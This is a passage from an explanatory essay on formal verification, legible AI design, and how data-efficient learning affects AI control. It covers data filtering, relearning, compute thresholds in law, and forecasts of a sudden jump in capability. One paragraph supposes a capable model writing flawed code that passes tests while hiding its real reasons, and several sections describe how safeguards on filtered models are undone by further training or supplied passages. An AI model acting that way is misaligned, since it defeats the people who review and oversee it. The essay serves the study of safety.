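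ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this, but cancelled the plan in 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

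The programme is now building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs, and it is applying them to cybersecurity first. Its total budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. As of December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

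In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But Ammann notes that the effort needed to prove software correct has grown steeply with the software's size. She hopes that AI agents can now do most of this work. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a small, carefully examined program checks every step of their proofs.

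For systems that include neural networks, the programme plans to use *certificates*, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. In the Stalker proof, the certificate is the number 1.3, and checking it took two short calculations. A neural network could search for certificates of more complicated systems, and the checker would stay simple.

If the programme succeeds, it will show that AI can help make software much more secure. This would be less than ARIA first hoped, because a verified firewall does not limit what a powerful AI does with the access it legitimately has.

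### A proof covers only the model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in the code would not cause its landing software to fail. Their proof did not show that the rover would land safely, or even rule out a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

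Dickson considers the most serious AI threats much too complicated to model. He argues that a verifier would need to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to predict whether it would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesis machine would not show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

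One reply published under the essay is that Dickson has picked an impossibly broad goal. Supporters of verification have proposed synthesis machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and proving this doesn't require a simulated body. That is a good answer for pathogens on a list, but the machines would give no protection against new ones. Martinez Suñe also disputes Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

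Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and suggest including that uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent, this minimum is 90 per cent after 100 steps but 37 per cent after 1,000. So a guarantee for an AI that acts over long periods needs an extremely accurate model.

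They suggest handling people, whom nobody can predict exactly, by having the world model list everything a person might do and the verifier check every case. A self-driving car could assume, for example, that a pedestrian may step in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This works because people's movements have physical limits. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could do the same for human psychology. If a chatbot's users might respond to any message in any way, a verifier could approve almost nothing the chatbot writes.

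In defence of using world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That argument is persuasive. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an accurate model could exist inside an AI in a form that people can't audit and a verifier can't use.

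In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace other safety work. He also argues that offering such tools instead of general-purpose AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA's new focus fits the use he favours and avoids much of Dickson's objection, since software is already made of symbols.

### Building the whole system from readable parts

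In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the London company Conjecture proposed building AI that reasons in steps a person could follow. Its stated aim was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences), meaning that people should know in advance what the system cannot do, so that their safety doesn't depend on its having the right goals.

More recently, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* page describes building AI from components, using language models sparingly and training them for specific tasks. The company now presents this as a way to automate business workflows. Built In's *Conjecture* page listed it as having 17 employees and still working on the idea in June 2026. Dividing a job into steps lets a person check what passes between them. But if a step uses a language model, the model's internal workings are as hard to understand as before.

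In *Research Agenda Synthesizing Standalone World Models* (2025), the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes building a powerful model of the world instead of an agent. The model would have no goals of its own and would consist of code people can read. Ruthenis compares reading it to learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at the same time.

The method is to search for the shortest program, measured in a language such as Python, that reproduces a large and varied collection of data. Like DreamCoder's library, such a program would define each recurring thing only once, such as a cat that appears in a million photographs. It would also avoid large neural networks, because specifying every weight would make the program longer. If the world consists of layers of simpler parts, as Ruthenis believes, the shortest program should have the same layers, and a reader could learn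 them one at a time.

However, the shortest program is often not the clearest. Programmers sometimes compete to write the shortest code for a task, and the results are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects to handle this with practical adjustments. A commenter makes the deeper objection that some programs would be hard to understand in any language. Ruthenis replies that part of the hope is that our universe does not require such programs.

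Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. Ruthenis considers the theory for learning abstractions from suitable data well developed. Recognising a familiar abstraction in a new form still lacks a formal definition, and work on sorting raw data into suitable sets has barely begun. Ruthenis's funding proposal, *Synthesizing Standalone World Models*, gives an optimistic estimate of three to five years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $50,000 grant in 2026. Thomas Larsen, who had earlier directed $40,000 to the project, thinks it will probably not work but is cheap and neglected enough to be worth trying. As of March 2026, Ruthenis was still working on the project and looking for more funders.

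### Would the alternatives be any easier to read?

Some writers on AI safety think it is a mistake to blame neural networks for being unreadable, because a model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent a large part of what people know and would be hard to understand in any form. They also point out that brains, the only other systems known to produce general intelligence, are even harder to study. Researchers can copy a network exactly, stop it at any point and read every number in it.

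A system built from explicit rules can still be too large for a person to read. Cyc has 30 million rules, and reading one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take 250 years. Even then, the reader would not know how the rules interact. Such size seems hard to avoid in a very capable system. The AI researcher Shane Legg proved, roughly, that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. A very capable system therefore can't be small, whether people design it or train it.

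But people can work with large systems too. No one understands every line of a modern game engine or a large epidemic simulator, yet teams repair and extend them, because the parts have names, documented purposes and limited connections. People wrote these programs for others to read, an advantage that machine-written programs may lack. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines, which is still manageable, but a similar model of a city could be enormous.

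Researchers have learned to interpret parts of neural networks. By 2023 they had worked out the complete procedure used by some small networks and found individual units that respond to a concept such as Catholicism. They had also edited a language model so that its answers placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They could redirect a maze-solving network by changing a single internal value, but only to about half of the locations in the maze.

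These results weaken the claim that networks are inherently unreadable, but they cover only a small part of any large model. Networks also tend to store many concepts in overlapping sets of units, so a researcher who finds one place where a concept matters can't be sure there are no others. In the Stalker program, by contrast, a search for the retreat variable finds every line that uses it.

Designers can also get part of the benefit without making the whole system readable. If one network predicts the world and a separate one evaluates outcomes, people know where to look for the system's goals, even if they can't yet read either network.

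### Who wrote the program?

People can read a program without learning why its author wrote it that way. A neural network set the threshold of 2.8, and if asked why, it might not give the real reason. A capable model could also write flawed code that passes every test and looks harmless to a reviewer.

Verification is the best reply to this worry, because a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the program. But the specification has to be right. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list, and our specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so we also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If the model that writes the program also writes the specification, someone still has to check the specification for gaps like this.

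Ammann acknowledges that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Reviewers would have far less to read than the full code, but they would need to understand what they read very well. How much AI can help them still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions.

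### What legibility might cost

A readable system could also be less capable. In the discussion of Ruthenis's agenda, one commenter guessed that a readable world model extracted from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. The commenter called this a wild guess, and no experiment supports a particular estimate.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower with visible notes alone than when it also kept its hidden reasoning. The notes were fairly easy to follow. In one game, the model recorded the turn number, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and that it was facing west. ARC Prize reports that at the highest reasoning setting, the test cost about $26,100 with notes alone and $17,300 with hidden reasoning, and that keeping the hidden reasoning reduced the number of tokens by 49 per cent on games the model solved both ways.

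This may be a drawback of legibility, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways. The one with hidden reasoning condensed long histories, so the model with notes alone may have lost more of the earlier information. A fairer experiment would give the model equally good memory in both conditions and require that memory to be readable in only one.

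## How would learning from less data change the control of advanced AI?

A system can learn from very little data and still be unreadable, as TabPFN and EfficientZero V2 show. Whether a system is designed or trained, data efficiency itself affects how well developers can limit what the system knows and whether regulators would notice it.

### A training set that people can read

A person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need a little over three years to read the 100 million words a child encounters by age twelve. Ten people could do it in four months. The roughly 25 trillion words in DeepSeek-V4's corpus would take more than 800,000 person-years, so developers of large models have to rely on software to inspect most of their training data.

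With a small enough training set, reviewers could check every document for errors, dangerous instructions or behaviour the system should not copy. If training also took little computation, developers could remove a suspect document, retrain the system and see whether a fault disappeared. Such retraining would often be impractical with current methods, because many of them save data by using more computation.

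If a learner needs only a few documents, each one also has more influence on it, so reviewers' mistakes would matter more. Nobody has yet trained a capable general-purpose model on a corpus this small.

### Taking a subject out of the data

Developers can already remove a single subject from a large corpus. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

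The filter had two stages. The first searched the corpus for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with at least two of the terms went to the second stage, a small neural network that classified them as about the unwanted subject or not. The word search cleared more than 90 per cent of documents, so filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search caught, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main corpus.

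O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They had to choose their test questions carefully, because picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test. On a harder version, in which the model judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

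The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid *circuit breaking*, an alternative method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful material, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

However, the filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so if a model can combine many passages into a plan.

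### How quickly a model relearns

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later tried to make relearning harder, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the corpus, then used some of them for *suppression* during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they adjusted the weights once to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

They measured how much more training on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters.

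| Safeguard | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| The same, with unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual words and word pieces | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Filtering individual tokens keeps the harmless parts of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. It also mentions that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that did not seem to be in their training data, so even a perfect filter may not entirely prevent a model from learning a subject.

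100,000 tokens is about 77,000 words, or one novel. This result isn't directly comparable with *Deep Ignorance*, whose models resisted relearning through 305 million tokens of training, because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer questions about specific facts. The result is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model can relearn medicine from so little text.

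Suppression was more effective in larger models. It raised the number of tokens required threefold at 113 million parameters and twentyfold at a billion. Filtering alone became slightly less effective as models grew, with the number required falling from 0.13 million to 0.10 million.

A much more efficient learner would weaken both safeguards. Core Automation wants models that need 100 times less data. If such a model also relearned 100 times faster, about 245 documents would have the same effect on it as the 24,453 documents used in the attack had on O'Brien and colleagues' models. Documents that the filter misses would also matter more. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about a dangerous technique and the filter catches 99 per cent of them. A learner that needs hundreds of documents could not learn the technique from the remaining ten, but one that needs five could.

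Data efficiency makes it easier to remove a subject completely from a model's training data, but harder to keep the model from learning it afterwards. Developers can still control what a model reads if it stays on their servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users, but nobody can enforce that restriction on a model that people have downloaded.

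### Laws that count computation

Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a network with 200 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens once uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk*, which gives its developer extra duties.

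If the same network could learn as much from 100 billion tokens, one pass would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold. But if training required 100 passes over those tokens, it would again take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Needing less data therefore helps a developer avoid the threshold only if the total computation also falls. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it usually won't, because most known ways of saving data use more computation. The essay concludes that limits on computing power are unlikely to become irrelevant, but expresses much less confidence about limits on running a finished model.

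More and more models exceed the EU threshold. Tech Jack Solutions' *EU AI Act Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a count of 12 notable models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating the 2023 figure. According to the National Law Review, amendments in 2026 postponed many of the Act's other rules but left these on schedule. The Act also allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

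California's *SB 53* (2025) has a higher threshold and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

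A small company with a very efficient learner could escape all of these duties. A designed system might escape them even if it used enormous amounts of computation, because the law covers only models "trained on a broad data set". The legislature anticipated part of this problem, noting that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

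Ordinary algorithmic progress is already weakening fixed computation thresholds. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At those rates, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in 20 to 27 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that developers who are catching up will improve about twentyfold in a year, which would shorten that tenfold reduction to nine months. The forecast is very uncertain, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

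### Testing a system that keeps learning

Suppose a company tests a system in January and finds that it cannot break into a certain kind of computer network. In March a customer gives it ten technical manuals, and after processing them it can. The January test was accurate, but it measured only what the system could do before it had the manuals.

SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers must explain how they decide what counts as a substantial modification. A system that learns from a customer's manuals could change a great deal without its developer modifying or releasing anything.

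Testers could measure what a system is able to learn by giving it study material and time to practise, then testing it again. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they took models trained on filtered data, trained them further and gave them passages containing the answers. Choosing the material would be difficult, because a system that needs only a few documents could learn something dangerous from any of a huge number of small collections.

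This problem arises only if the system keeps what it learns. TabPFN adapts to a new table without changing its weights, so it starts over with the next one. An operator could also erase a system's memory after each job, or regularly restore the version that passed the tests. Either measure would make the system less useful to customers who want it to improve with experience.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

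In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a forecast about efficient learners, Steven Byrnes expects a small group to develop *superintelligence* with almost no warning. He thought this would probably happen 5 to 25 years from then. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain.

Byrnes assumes that language models will never get that far and that a different kind of algorithm will. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, consists of many similar units, and its design has to fit in a small genome. Yet the same design allowed people to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found.

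He also believes this algorithm will need very little computation, and guesses that training it to human level will take about a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. By his figure for GPT-4, that is 2 × 10²² operations, or 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this, and governments could hardly track them.

Finally, Byrnes expects the last stage of research to be short. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing. The new kind of system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess, so it would be unimpressive until it was nearly finished. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. That would leave little opportunity to test weaker versions or pass new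 laws.

Byrnes aims some of this argument at the kind of research that supporters of designed systems do. He writes that people trying to replace language models often describe their work with words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks most of these people are sincere but mistaken, and that they could win support from those who want to slow AI down.

### Replies to Byrnes

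Ryan Greenblatt, whose program-writing method did well on ARC, objects in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* that a crude version of a new technology usually comes before a good one. He expects developers to combine early versions of the new algorithm with language models and run them on large clusters. He thinks such a system would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He puts the chance of a strict form of Byrnes's scenario, with a jump in under two weeks, at about 3 per cent, but he thinks safety researchers underrate the possibility of a large, sudden advance.

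Another commenter argues that evolution works by small improvements, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. The commenter concludes that researchers would also get partial benefits before they found the whole algorithm. A third commenter replies that people copying a steam engine might get nothing from it until they added the last part. This is a fair point, because researchers may not find the parts in the order that evolution did.

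The history of language models gives some support to Greenblatt's emphasis on large clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations it tested in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* explains that most of the total came from methods that save proportionally more as computation grows. A small project would have gained much less from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting computation would not work.

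Byrnes answers that such gains depend on language models' heavy use of data and computation, so they are a poor guide to a different kind of algorithm. He replies to the LessWrong essay that even if priors, brain size and practice explain people's data efficiency, his estimate rests mainly on how much computation the brain performs.

Byrnes's premise about language models has become somewhat harder to defend. In 2025 he expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines. GPT-6 Astra has since finished most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person. But those games are far simpler than founding and running a large company, the kind of project he says language models will never manage alone. His claim about the brain is harder to test. He compares the future algorithm, shortly before its breakthrough, to *probabilistic programming* today,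 a field with a few good benchmark results and little commercial use. Modest results from systems such as BPL fit that comparison, so they aren't evidence against his claim, but they don't support it either because most small fields stay small.

### Spreading power more widely

Case and Danger, who built AlexNot, think AI that learns with fewer resources could help prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. They argue that AI with more symbolic parts could run on computers people already own. They released their program for anyone to use or change, including a version that runs on a personal computer. They don't want the field to abandon neural networks, and their paper sketches ways for language models to turn themselves into partly symbolic systems.

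Lower costs would let more people build AI, but they may not reduce the largest companies' advantage. If a system becomes 1,000 times cheaper to run, a company with a large data centre can run 1,000 times as many copies. Byrnes expects this to matter a lot, because the first powerful system could use its lead to acquire more chips.

Case and Danger and Byrnes both predict that many people will have access to efficient AI. They disagree mainly about how capable it will be. A program that solves puzzles and finds equations gives its users some independence and is unlikely to endanger anyone else. If the same hardware could run something far more capable than a person, people who want to cause harm would have access to it too, and regulators could not rely on supervising a small group of companies.

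### Which effects depend on design?

Learning from less data produces few of these effects by itself. The table shows what else each effect requires and what changes if people wrote the system's knowledge or procedures explicitly.

| Effect | What it requires besides data efficiency | What explicit design changes |
|---|---|---|
| People can review all the training data | Nothing | They must also review the written rules and libraries |
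| A removed subject stays out | Control over what the system reads later | Deleting a separate store of facts is exact, but so is copying it back |
| A system escapes compute thresholds | Less total computation | It may also fall outside the legal definition of a covered model |
| Safety tests go out of date | Memory that lasts from one job to the next | Inspectors can compare the system's library before and after, if its additions are readable |
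| A small project makes a sudden jump | A general algorithm, little computation and a short final stage of research | Nothing in Byrnes's argument depends on it |
| Power spreads more widely | Low running costs and open access | Users can repair and adapt a readable system without its original developer |

The law is harder to apply to programs written by language models. When a coding agent writes a controller for a machine, the law counts the operations used to train the agent's language model. The controller itself may not need a neural network, and people can share it as a text file with anyone who has an ordinary computer.
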